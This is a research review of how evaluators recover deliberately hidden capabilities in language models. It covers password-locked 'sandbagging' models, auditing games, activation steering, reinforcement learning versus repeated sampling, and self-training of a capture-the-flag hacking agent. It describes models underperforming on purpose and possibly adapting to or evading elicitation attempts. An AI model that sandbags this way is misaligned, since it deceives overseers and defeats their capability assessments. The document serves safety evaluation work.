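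That sequence has since become a method in its own right. Tan and colleagues mention 2026 work in which Ryd and others fine-tuned sandbagging models on weak demonstrations and then applied reinforcement learning. The method suits hacking or laboratory work, where an evaluator may be able to write a clumsy or partial solution but not an expert one. Very weak supervision can still leave much of the skill hidden, as in the experiment The Decoder reported.

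### Other researchers' locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues made both the locked models and the methods for unlocking them, so the results needed checking on models that other people had made. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 benchmark by Hofstätter and others, provided one such check. According to Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, it compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which adds a fixed adjustment to a model's internal signals as it runs. Prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden performance, but steering failed. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked. Hofstätter and others therefore recommended fine-tuning.

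In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues published a harder check, an exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. A "red team" prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest, and a "blue team" had to work out which were which. Cedar underperformed on many tests, but Oak did so only on InterCode CTF, a set of hacking exercises in which the model uses command-line tools to find a hidden string.

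For the first 160 person-hours, the blue team could not train the models. It relied mostly on prompting, with worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, and looked for surprising improvements. This was unreliable because some honest models gained more from the prompts than Cedar did, and even irrelevant text sometimes raised an honest model's score. The team classified one of the five models correctly.

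The team then had another 80 person-hours to train the models. For each test, it took one transcript in which a Claude Opus model solved a task that the original model struggled with. It fine-tuned the model on that transcript many times and kept the version that scored highest on the test. This fully restored Cedar's performance and raised it above the level the password brought out. The team now recognised Cedar as a sandbagger, but still classified only two of the five models correctly.

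The most relevant result for dangerous capabilities came after the exercise ended. The blue team had run out of time to train on tool-using tasks. When the researchers later gave Oak a single demonstration of a hacking exercise, its score on InterCode CTF rose by 35 points. This shows that the method works, but the researchers already knew that Oak was sandbagging on that test, so it doesn't show that the blue team would have found the hidden ability in time.

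The password raises Oak's score by only 13 points, so more than half of the 35-point gain from training must come from something other than unlocking the hidden capability. Memorising the example would add only about 1.3 points, because the test had 78 exercises. Choosing the best of several trained versions by their test scores inflates the result somewhat, but probably not by 20 points. One transcript is also too short to teach much about hacking in general. Most likely, the original model was already doing worse than it could, perhaps because it handled the tools clumsily, and training on the example fixed this too.

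Gains on tasks where nobody had hidden anything point the same way:

| Model and test | Hidden by the lock | Gain from one demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Oak, hacking exercises | 13 points | 35 points |
| Oak, part of a reasoning test (BIG-Bench Hard) | Not a target | 7 points |
| Baobab (honest), graduate-level science questions | Nothing | 10 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B (honest), part of BIG-Bench Hard | Nothing | 10 points |

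Because of these gains, the blue team could not tell a sandbagger from an honest model that had been tested badly. The gains are much less of a problem for an evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model is. If an honest model improves by 10 points after one example, its earlier score was too low, and the evaluator needs the higher one. The researchers similarly think that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, so it may be best to train for full performance without determining why the score was low.

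A higher score after training is not always a more accurate measure of a model's ability. In noughts and crosses, a single demonstration raised most models' scores to nearly 100 per cent, even for models that weren't hiding any ability. The computer opponent always made the same replies, so a model could win every game by repeating the demonstrated moves.

The choice of demonstration mattered too. Training Cedar on a science question raised its score on the hacking exercises by 17 points, but demonstrations from other tests barely raised Oak's hacking score. A model that underperforms on only one kind of task may therefore need training on that kind of task. The team also tried training the models to stop refusing harmful requests. Hofstätter and others had found this useful for some locked models, but here it recovered nothing and mostly made the models worse. Taylor and colleagues suggest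 the results differed because earlier studies had used requests much closer to the tests.

None of this tested a self-training loop, because the demonstrations came from a stronger model, as they had for code and mathematics in 2024. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a summary of the exercise for general readers, acknowledges that good demonstrations may be infeasible for messier, open-ended tasks and that external testers do not always have permission to train the model. Taylor and colleagues propose reinforcement learning for cases where people can judge an answer but not write one, but did not try it. The evidence that training a model on its own successes can recover a skill therefore still comes mainly from the 2024 experiments with seven-billion-parameter models.

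### Is the lock just a switch?

Supervised fine-tuning remains the most widely adopted way to recover hidden performance, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). But two other studies from 2026 bypassed similar locks without any training, which showed how simple the locks are.

Le and colleagues ran locked models on about 40 questions, once with the password and once without. They averaged each model's internal signals at selected layers in each condition and took the difference to get a single direction separating honest from underperforming behaviour. They then ran the locked model again without the password, but set its internal signals along that direction to the honest value. Across eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered 94 to 101 per cent of the hidden performance on multiple-choice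 questions, as much as fine-tuning did. Two to five pairs of examples were enough to find the direction.

As the researchers moved the signal from its locked value towards its honest one, accuracy stayed low until a threshold a little over halfway, then jumped. This would explain why nudging the signal, as in ordinary steering, often fails. The nudge would stop short of the threshold.

Tan and colleagues found that changing the signal at one well-chosen layer was enough in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96 per cent. This method failed on "circuit-broken" models, which are trained further to scramble their internal signals across many layers whenever the password is absent. The researchers restored those models' performance by feeding in stored signals from the password.

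Both methods are limited as ways to elicit hidden capabilities, because the evaluator needs either examples of the model behaving honestly or the password, and someone testing an unfamiliar model may have neither. They may also help explain why a single demonstration opens a lock in the training experiments. If the lock is close to a single switch, the demonstration would only have to push the model past a threshold to make a complete and well-practised skill available, without rebuilding the skill or connecting its parts.

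A few lucky successes could be enough for the self-training loop to start unlocking a hidden capability, and the model's success rate would then rise much faster than if it had to improve at the task step by step. A loop that does well on password-locked models might therefore do much worse on a skill that a model has only partly learned.

### Would a naturally hidden skill come back as easily?

Greenblatt and colleagues raise several doubts about this themselves. The one most relevant to the loop is that a real model might never produce a working answer for the loop to build on. Their locked model sometimes did, because the researchers had trained the weak model to imitate the strong one. This made the locked model's visible behaviour a poor copy of its hidden behaviour, and a poor copy of a correct program sometimes works. An attack on a browser, by contrast, may need five steps in the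 right order, and a model that completes four gets the same mark as one that does nothing, unless the grader gives partial credit.

They also note that the hidden skill was unusually prominent, or "salient", in the locked models. For code, the locking data covered about 1,535 problems, with a new strong answer to each in all eight passes, so the model had trained on roughly 12,000 good solutions to the same kind of problem just before anyone tried to unlock it. A model that picked up a dangerous skill from scattered material on the internet would not have had such concentrated training. Fine-tuning might need many more examples to bring that skill out, and a loop might need many more successes.

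Another worry was that locks added by fine-tuning are superficial and therefore easy to remove. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues built very small models, with 18 million parameters, that applied a sequence of simple functions to four numbers. They trained some models to do the task properly before adding the lock, and trained others on the task and the lock together from the start. The second group needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock to the same extent, but still only a small number. Models trained on more locking data were also harder to unlock.

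This gives some reassurance about training on demonstrations but much less about self-training, because the researchers unlocked these models with correct examples. Needing four times as many examples is a minor problem if someone can write them. In self-training, they have to come from the model's own rare successes. At a success rate of 0.2 per cent, each success takes about 500 attempts on average, so collecting four times as many would take thousands of extra attempts.

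In one respect, locked models may be harder to recover than models that underperform for ordinary reasons. Locking trains a model, over thousands of examples, to give bad answers to exactly the problems in the test. A model that does badly because of a confusing prompt or an unfamiliar tool has not been trained to fail. Its score may rise after one or two rounds, as the honest models in the 2025 exercise improved after one example. Whether this outweighs the reasons locked models are easier to recover probably depends on the skill, and nobody can measure it directly without a natural case in which the true ability is known.

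Greenblatt and colleagues consider their results less informative about these innocent failures than about deliberate sandbagging, where a model would have the whole skill but withhold it. Some of the 2026 evidence supports using password locks to imitate sandbagging. Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model, without a password, to answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested a test, and found the same switch-like structure. Restoring the honest signal recovered 99 per cent of the hidden performance.

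But that model had no reason of its own to underperform and did nothing to protect the behaviour. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model which sandbags in pursuit of a goal might adapt to elicitation attempts, for instance by performing well only on tasks that look like training. It could also avoid producing any successes for the loop to reinforce. Researchers have since tested this possibility by building models that do so.

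## Does retraining show anything that repeated sampling would not?

The self-training loop can only reinforce successes that the model already produces, which gives reason to doubt that training shows anything repeated sampling would not. If a model solves a task once in 200 attempts on average, an evaluator who samples 1,000 attempts has a more than 99 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. Measuring pass@k at a large enough k would then reveal the ability without changing the model's weights.

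*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this argument. Unless something outside the model helps it explore, reinforcement learning mostly changes how often the model produces solutions it could already produce, and can make them more common or cause the model to lose them.

### More reliable, but no broader

Most of this debate stems from an experiment in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, in which Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. They drew up to 1,024 attempts per problem from each model, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. If training adds new abilities, the trained model should solve more problems than the original at any number of attempts, but if training only makes existing solutions more frequent,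 its lead should shrink as the number of attempts grows.

The lead shrank and then usually reversed. On a mathematics benchmark called Minerva, an untrained model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. The researchers also trained a seven-billion-parameter model themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others:

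| Model | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.2% | 69.1% | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 42.5% | 64.3% |

Training nearly tripled the chance of solving a new problem on the first attempt, but the share of problems the model could solve within 256 attempts fell by about five percentage points. The same happened on the problems it had trained on.

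On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a hard school competition, one model solved 23 at least once before training and 19 after, all of them among the original 23. In a sample of programming problems, however, another model solved one problem after training that it had never solved before, and failed to solve four that it previously had.

A model could guess the right answer to a mathematics problem if it had enough tries, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school-level questions, the untrained model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems it rarely solved, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The pattern was the same on the programming problems, where guessing is nearly impossible because an answer has to pass every unit test.

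They also measured how probable the trained model's answers were according to the original model, and found that the original would readily give similar answers. That test used only two problems, so it adds little evidence. By contrast, training on worked solutions from a stronger model raised performance at every number of samples, k.

These results show that a trained model's pass@1 can understate what a model can do. After 450 steps, the trained model in the table solved 28.3 per cent of new problems on the first attempt, while the untrained model solved 69.1 per cent within 256 attempts. The gap was more than 40 points with all six reinforcement-learning algorithms the researchers tried. An attacker who can easily check attempts would solve many more problems by sampling the untrained model repeatedly than the trained model's pass@1 suggests.

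Later work has found the same crossing on other models. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training, describes a test that cost about three dollars. Reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 2.1 points, but the original model solved more problems than the trained one when each had 64 attempts per problem (k = 64).

### Sharpening, and whether sampling can imitate it

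Researchers call this effect *sharpening*, because training concentrates probability on answers the model already tends to give. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) analysed a version in which the model grades itself. The model makes N attempts at each prompt and scores them, for example by their log-probability, log π(y|x). It then trains on the highest-scoring attempt.

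This kind of training cannot add information, since all the data came from the model. It can still help because models are often better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. For example, computing the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most probable answer can require an enormous search. After training on the results of that search, the model doesn't have to repeat it. Huang and colleagues prove that this works if the original model has enough "coverage", meaning that it already gives good answers a reasonable probability. In theory, a form of reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can succeed without that condition.

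If training only sharpens a model, a better sampling method might produce the same answers without training. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by drawing answers in proportion to π(y|x)^α, with α = 4, so that an answer twice as probable as another becomes sixteen times as probable.

Lowering the temperature also favours probable answers, but it works one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose starting with word A leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, while starting with word B leads to three answers with probability 0.2 each. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling squares the total probability of each starting word, which gives 0.4² = 0.16 for A and 0.6² = 0.36 for B, so it favours B. Karan and Du's method squares the probability of each complete answer before adding them up, which gives 0.16 for A and 3 × 0.2² = 0.12 for B, so it favours A,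 which leads to the most probable complete answer.

Nobody can compute these probabilities for every possible answer, so their method, *power sampling*, approximates them. The model writes a draft in blocks. The sampler repeatedly picks a random point in the draft, has the model rewrite everything after it, and decides whether to keep the new version according to how probable the model finds each one. This produces about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. For a seven-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, the share of problems solved with one final answer was:

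| Method | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO, trained on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling came close to GRPO on mathematics and science and beat it on programming, which the GRPO training had not included. Lowering the temperature alone produced about two thirds of GRPO's gain on mathematics. An evaluator who compares a trained model with the original model sampled at poorly chosen settings will therefore credit training with improvements that better settings would have produced.

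But power sampling uses no grader, so it is a poor substitute for the loop on tasks that the model rarely solves. Suppose the model gives the correct answer 2 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. With α = 4, the wrong answer goes from 5 times as probable as the correct one to 625 times as probable. A grader would reject the wrong answer and keep the correct one, however rare it was.

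Results on harder problems fit this reasoning. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested a four-billion-parameter model on 120 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning raised its pass@1 from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent, while power sampling gave no consistent gain. Across three models, power sampling recovered only 18 to 27 per cent of the improvement from training, even on the easier MATH500 problems.

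With 256 attempts per problem (k = 256), the untrained model caught up with the trained one, solving 61.6 per cent of the AIME problems against 61.4 per cent. So the sceptics were right that training did not increase the number of problems the model could solve, but nobody had found a way to make the untrained model as reliable as the trained one without a grader.

Some of that reliability came from very small changes. The trained model usually began its answers with "Alright". Forcing the untrained model to begin with that word recovered 35 per cent of the gain in pass@1, so a prompt could have produced part of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues then let the untrained model write the answers but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was about 4 per cent of the time. This hybrid recovered about 90 per cent of the gain and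 solved 67.5 per cent of the problems at k = 256, significantly more than the trained model. Its lead over the untrained model could be due to chance, but the result suggests that a trained model can hold useful knowledge that its own pass@k doesn't reveal, because training also made its answers less varied.

### Problems the original model never solved

On the sceptical view, training will not enable a model to solve problems that it originally failed however often it tried. The best-known claim to the contrary comes from ProRL, a 2025 project in which Liu and others ran reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report in *RL Grokking Recipe* that ProRL extended the range of two-dimensional letter puzzles a model could solve, in an area where the original model did poorly. They also point out that such evidence often comes from large, mixed training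 sets, which makes it hard to tell how the model found its new solutions.

The researchers built a cleaner test from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players design machines that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the machines and wrote new puzzles, so the model could not have seen the solutions. A four-billion-parameter model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Training with a pass/fail grader failed because there were no successes to reinforce.

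The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a machine passed. After about 100 steps, they switched back to pass/fail scoring. The model solved fewer than 1 per cent of puzzles for about another 450 steps, and then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100 per cent.

The original model had no successes in 12,800 attempts, so its average success rate was probably below 0.03 per cent. Repeated sampling would have needed at least thousands of attempts per puzzle, so here training revealed something that a realistic amount of sampling would not. But this result depended on partial credit, which the basic loop does not use, and on about 346,000 attempts (768 at each of the 450 steps before the jump). Even a success rate of 0.01 per cent would have produced about 35 successes in that many attempts, enough for the model to learn from.

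Outside help can also get a model past the barrier. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, identified problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of these problems and then ran ordinary reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 across five models rose by 9.8 points, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points. The 0.5-point drop is more relevant to an evaluator who has no teacher.

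A flat or falling pass@k can also hide gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training and found that some problems unsolved in 256 attempts became solvable, while a larger number became unsolvable. If the lost problems are easy ones, an evaluator could combine the results of the original and retrained models to cover more problems than either does alone.

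Counts of newly solved problems need a control, because a model may solve a problem for the first time by chance. If its true success rate on a problem is 0.2 per cent, it will fail all 256 attempts about 60 per cent of the time. Another 256 attempts by the *same* model would have about a 40 per cent chance of making the problem appear newly solvable. To measure how much retraining contributed, the evaluator also has to give the model from before retraining a second set of attempts.

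Such noise complicates the evidence from agents, which are models that use tools over several steps. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes training a seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, for example to find a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts at each question, the original model solved 77 of 100 such questions and the trained model solved 81. The trained model solved five that the original missed, and missed one that the original solved.

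Zhai and colleagues take this as proof that training expanded the agent's abilities, but the evidence is fairly weak. On 100 mathematics problems outside the training, the trained model solved three that it had not solved before and failed three that it had, so a few changes in either direction are normal. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would split at least as unevenly as five to one about 22 per cent of the time.

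Their comparison with supervised fine-tuning is stronger. A model trained on expert solutions to the same 200 training questions solved only 73 of the two-search questions. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved all but one of those 73, plus nine others. A split at least as uneven as nine to one would occur by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. For this kind of task, learning from its own attempts seems to have helped the model more than imitating expert solutions.

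Other work on agents is consistent with Zhai and colleagues' main claim. *KARL* (2026) reports that a search agent's best score among k attempts rose at every k with each round of training. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also found that trained agents continued to outperform the original as k grew.

### Where the dispute stands

*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) describes the question as "under active debate". Much recent work tries to explain why both sides can be right. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) argues that training mostly reuses features the original model already has, which favours easy problems. Learning hard problems can extend what the model solves, but it also makes the model forget some easy ones. This forgetting cancels the gain on well-practised kinds of problem, but the model has less to forget on unfamiliar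 ones.

The model's earlier training may matter as well. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to partly trained models. This raised both pass@1 and pass@32, unless the model had first been trained on correct solutions to the same questions, in which case only pass@1 rose.

There is good evidence that, on mathematics problems graded pass/fail, enough sampling finds about as many solutions as training does, and often more. The clearest exceptions involve grading with partial credit or training with a teacher. The evidence is less settled for agents, which matter most here because many dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a network, take many steps.

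### Why reliability matters

Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and the model gets each one right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The whole attack then works about 1 per cent of the time (0.8^20). If training raises the success rate at each step to 98 per cent, the attack works about 67 per cent of the time (0.98^20).

| | 80% per step | 98% per step |
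|---|---|---|
| 20 steps, one attempt | 1.2% | 67% |
| 20 steps, 256 attempts | 95% | almost 100% |
| 40 steps, one attempt | 0.013% | 45% |
| 40 steps, 256 attempts | 3% | almost 100% |

After 20 training steps, the chance of success in a single attempt is almost sixty times higher. The untrained model would need about 95 attempts to have the same chance of at least one success. Pass@256 barely changes, so a researcher who looked only at large k would conclude that training had added almost nothing.

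Whether an attacker can make 95 attempts depends on the task. Someone looking for a flaw in a program can test attacks on a private copy until one works, but someone breaking into a monitored network may set off an alarm at the first mistake. In laboratory work, each attempt could take weeks and use scarce materials, and a person without training may not be able to tell a correct procedure from a plausible wrong one. For that person, pass@256 is a poor measure of the danger, because 255 of the 256 answers might be wrong.

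The longer attack shows why results for agents may differ from results for mathematics problems. At 40 steps, the untrained model would probably fail all 256 attempts, and the trained model would almost certainly succeed at least once. The problem would seem to an evaluator to go from unsolvable to solvable, even though training had only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do. Some of the gains in studies of agents could therefore come from greater reliability rather than new skills. Real steps are not independent, and an agent can often notice a mistake and recover, so the exact figures in practice will differ from these.

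An evaluator therefore has reason to report both pass@k on the original model and pass@1 after training. Pass@k indicates what an attacker with a good grader could get from the original model if they were willing to sample many times. Pass@1 after training indicates what someone could get on the first try if an attacker or the developer had trained the model this way.

### Did training reveal the ability or teach it?

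When a score rises after training, the model may have had the ability already, or the training may have given it a new one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines elicitation as raising the probability of behaviours the model can already reach, and creation as expanding the set of behaviours it can reach. The training method does not determine which of these happens, since good demonstrations can teach a model something new and reinforcement learning may only strengthen what is there.

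Whether a model already had an ability or gained it from retraining depends partly on how many attempts we allow. As Yue and colleagues note, even picking tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. It makes no sense to say that a model "has" the ability to solve every problem it could solve by chance in this way. It is more useful to ask how much the training had to add, and there are several ways to investigate this.

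The simplest way to tell whether training released an ability or taught it is to look at the amount of data. When a single demonstration was enough to unlock a model, or to raise an honest model's score in the 2025 auditing exercise, the ability was probably already there. The Manufactoria model needed hundreds of puzzles and several hundred thousand attempts to master a language nobody had used before, which looks much more like teaching. Its score also jumped suddenly, as a locked model's might, so a sudden jump alone doesn't show that training has released a hidden skill.

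Another approach is to leave some kinds of task out of the training and see whether the model improves on them too. In the password experiments, training on algebra restored performance across all of mathematics, as one would expect if it had removed a single obstacle. If a model improves only on tasks very like the training examples, that suggests teaching or memorisation. The test is imperfect because a newly learned skill can also carry over to other tasks. Sun and colleagues found that their trained models coped with harder versions of familiar problems and with new combinations of skills, but did poorly when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

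Control models can help to distinguish a skill taught by retraining from one the model already had. An evaluator could take a model that almost certainly lacks the skill, perhaps because its developers left the subject out of its training data, and train it on the same successful attempts. If it improves as much as the model under test, the attempts probably taught the skill. If it barely improves, the model under test must already have had some relevant ability. Both models need the same examples, because a control that had to collect its own successes might find none and fail to improve for that reason.

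A different control replaces the grader's marks with random ones. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that random marks give the model no information about which answers are correct. If a model trained on them still improves, the improvement must come from what it had already learned, from the tasks' wording, or from some side effect of training.

Donoway and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure of how much useful information a model absorbs from its training data, in bits. It compares how surprising the model finds each answer just before training on it with how surprising the final model finds the same answers:

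EDL = Σ_i [−log₂ p_(i−1)(y_i|x_i)] − Σ_i [−log₂ p_n(y_i|x_i)]

Here p_(i−1) is the model after it has trained on the first i − 1 examples, and p_n is the model after all n. Suppose there are 100 examples, and each takes 10 bits to encode at first and 2 bits at the end. If the number falls to 2 bits after three examples, the first sum is 3 × 10 + 97 × 2 = 224 bits and the second is 200, so the model absorbed 24 bits. If it falls steadily across all 100 examples, the first sum is about 600 bits, and the model absorbed about 400. A large improvement in performance from few absorbed bits suggests that the model already had most of the skill before retraining.

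This measure suits training on demonstrations better than the self-training loop. The model generates the loop's examples itself, so it predicts them well from the start, and the measure would tend to be low whatever effect retraining had. The new information is in the grader's choice of which attempts to keep. At a 2 per cent success rate, a pass/fail mark carries about 0.14 bits on average, so 1,000 marks carry about 141 bits.

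That is very little information, but this does not prove that the model had the ability all along. The Hex network learned to play well from little more than the rules of the game, and a language model might similarly learn a new ability from a long enough retraining loop with a reliable grader.

Whether retraining teaches a model new abilities or reveals ones it already had often matters less for risk assessment than for science. If anyone can download the model and run the same retraining loop at modest cost, both kinds of ability add to the risk of releasing it, and Google DeepMind's target includes both.

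The distinction matters more when outsiders can only send prompts. An ability that retraining revealed is a direct concern, because a clever prompt might bring it out of the released model. An ability that retraining taught exists only in the evaluator's retrained copy, unless users can fine-tune the model or the developer later trains it on similar tasks. Counting taught abilities would therefore overstate what prompt-only users could do, but they belong in any estimate of the danger from stolen weights, since a thief could retrain the model too.

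## How far did self-training raise the score of a hacking agent?

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how much self-training would help an attacker with hacking tasks, and compared it with four other uses of the same small amount of computing time. The imagined attacker could change the model, its prompts and the software around it, but had no stronger model, expert advice or worked solutions. The study excluded outside help because it would make it harder to tell how much of the danger came from the model itself, which can matter for legal liability.

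In *The “Bubble” of Risk*, a blog post about the study, Wei pictures each model inside a bubble whose size depends on the changes an attacker can make. A developer makes the bubble larger by offering fine-tuning or allowing repeated queries.

### Capture the flag

The tasks were capture-the-flag exercises, which are common in computer-security competitions and teaching. Each one hides a secret string, called the flag, which a player can get only by overcoming the intended obstacle. A program checks the flag the agent submits.

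Flags are very hard to guess, so a match is strong evidence that the agent solved the exercise. A self-training loop therefore gets very few false successes, even on tasks the model rarely solves. The grader can still be wrong if the model has memorised a flag from a published solution, or if the organisers recorded the wrong flag. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned 658 old exercises into training environments for *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, and found four errors in the original collection. Where an exercise allowed it, they generated a new flag for every attempt, so a memorised one would not work.

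Grading is harder with real software than in capture-the-flag exercises. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training agents to reproduce known flaws in real programs. One existing grader accepts an answer if it crashes the flawed version of a program but not the repaired version. This grader rejects correct answers if the repair was incomplete, and unrelated changes between the two versions can also change the result. Capture-the-flag results therefore come from conditions that are unusually favourable to self-training.

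### Training on 33 successes

Wei and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight programming model with 32 billion parameters. They took their exercises from InterCode CTF, a collection of 100 tasks from a competition for high-school students. One demonstration had raised Oak's score on the same collection by 35 points. The researchers removed ten tasks that the agent could not solve, mostly because they relied on servers that had shut down. They split the rest into 54 development tasks and 36 test tasks of similar difficulty.

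The agent attempted the development tasks in a single run, with up to 20 rounds of interaction per task, and solved 33. The researchers split the records of those successes into 181 prompt-response pairs, then fine-tuned the model on them for 5 or 10 epochs (complete passes through the data). They based the method on STaR but left out its hints, so the only feedback was whether the agent had found the flag.

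Wei and colleagues report that the model trained for five epochs beat the original on the test tasks, whatever the number of attempts. Ten epochs gave a higher pass@1 on the development tasks, which included the training examples, but a lower pass@k at larger k on both sets, because the longer training made the model's attempts less varied. In an average run, the original agent failed 0.9 test tasks because it kept repeating the same response until it ran out of rounds, compared with 1.8 after ten epochs.

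The size of the improvement is unclear, because the paper's counts of failed tasks don't show one. The original agent failed 16.2 of the 36 test tasks on average, compared with 16.8 after five epochs and 16.6 after ten. Another table gives 15.1 failures for the original agent, a difference of about three percentage points in its average success rate. A training effect that small would be hard to detect. The reported improvement on new tasks may be real, but it is weak evidence that self-training makes an agent much more dangerous.

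### What else could the same budget buy?

Wei and colleagues then gave each method a budget of eight GPU-hours on H100 chips, which cost less than $36:

| Method | What it changes | What the budget allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Number of attempts | Up to 33 attempts of 20 rounds |
| More interaction | Rounds within an attempt | No further gain beyond 40 rounds, which took 2.53 GPU-hours |
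| Prompt refinement | The prompt, after each failure | Up to 15 attempts |
| Self-training | The model's weights | Training and testing in 7.1 GPU-hours, then at most 3 more attempts |
| Workflow refinement | The code that guides the agent | About 2 GPU-hours per redesign, then at most 3 more attempts |

Prompt refinement worked best. In this method, the model reads the record of its latest failure and writes advice for its next attempt, including one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try. This method accounts for the paper's headline result, that eight GPU-hours can improve an agent's performance by more than 40 per cent. That is a relative gain: the success rate with one attempt per task rose from 58 per cent for the original agent to a little over 81 per cent.

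Most of that gain comes from having more attempts. After ten attempts per task, the original agent had solved 80.6 per cent of the test tasks on average without prompt refinement and 81.4 per cent with it, a difference of 0.3 of a task. Refinement uses more computing time per attempt, but Wei and colleagues still found it ahead of repeated sampling when both had the same computing budget.

Self-training did poorly in this comparison because it used most of the budget before the agent could start retrying tasks. Collecting the successful attempts took 1.68 GPU-hours, fine-tuning took 4.30, and running the trained model on the test tasks took 1.12. The remaining budget allowed at most three more attempts at each task, for a total of four, while the untrained model could make 33. The untrained model left an average of 9.4 test tasks unsolved after four attempts and 7.0 after ten, so training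 would have had to improve the model a lot to make up for the lost attempts.

### Targets that allow only one attempt

The comparison changes if an attacker cannot keep trying. Wei and colleagues call a target "stateful" if it keeps the effects of earlier attempts. For example, a login page might lock an account after several wrong passwords. They call a target "non-stateful" if the attacker can reset or copy it. Repeated sampling and prompt refinement help little against a stateful target.

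An attacker who gets only one real attempt can still prepare for it, perhaps by studying the target, building a copy and training the model on that copy. The large amount of computing time that training takes matters less here, because the attacker cannot use that time for retries instead, and longer attempts stopped helping after 40 rounds.

Having many targets also favours training, because an attacker needs to do it only once. Collecting the successes and fine-tuning took about six GPU-hours, while one attempt at each of the 36 test tasks took 1.12. At that rate, one attempt at each of 3,600 similar targets would take 112 GPU-hours, and training would add only about 5 per cent. Refining the prompt separately for each target would still take a lot of compute per target, however many there were.

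These are reasons to expect self-training to rank higher in some situations, but the results do not show it winning. The paper's failure counts give these success rates for a single attempt at each test task:

| Agent | Tasks failed, out of 36 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original, up to 20 rounds | 16.2 | 55% |
| Original, up to 30 rounds | 15.1 | 58% |
| Self-trained, 5 epochs | 16.8 | 53% |
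| Self-trained, 10 epochs | 16.6 | 54% |
| Refined workflow, 2 iterations | 13.2 | 63% |
| Refined workflow, 9 iterations | 13.4 | 63% |

Workflow refinement had the clearest benefit. The model repeatedly rewrote the code that controls how the agent plans and uses its tools, and the researchers tested each version on the development tasks. This helped partly by eliminating failures in which the agent wrote commands in a format its software could not read. Preparation can therefore help when the agent cannot retry, but in this experiment changing the software around the model worked better than changing its weights.

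### How reliable is the result?

Thirty-six test tasks are too few to measure a small improvement precisely. If another researcher drew 36 similar tasks, the score could change because some happened to be easier or harder. For a success rate of 58 per cent, the standard error from the choice of tasks is at most

√(0.58 × 0.42 / 36) ≈ 0.08

or about eight percentage points. It reaches that maximum if the agent always solves some tasks and never solves the others. The paper's confidence intervals leave out this source of error, because they account only for variation between runs on the same tasks. A comparison of two agents on the same 36 tasks is more precise than either score alone, since a hard task lowers both scores. But the improvement could still be larger or smaller on other tasks.

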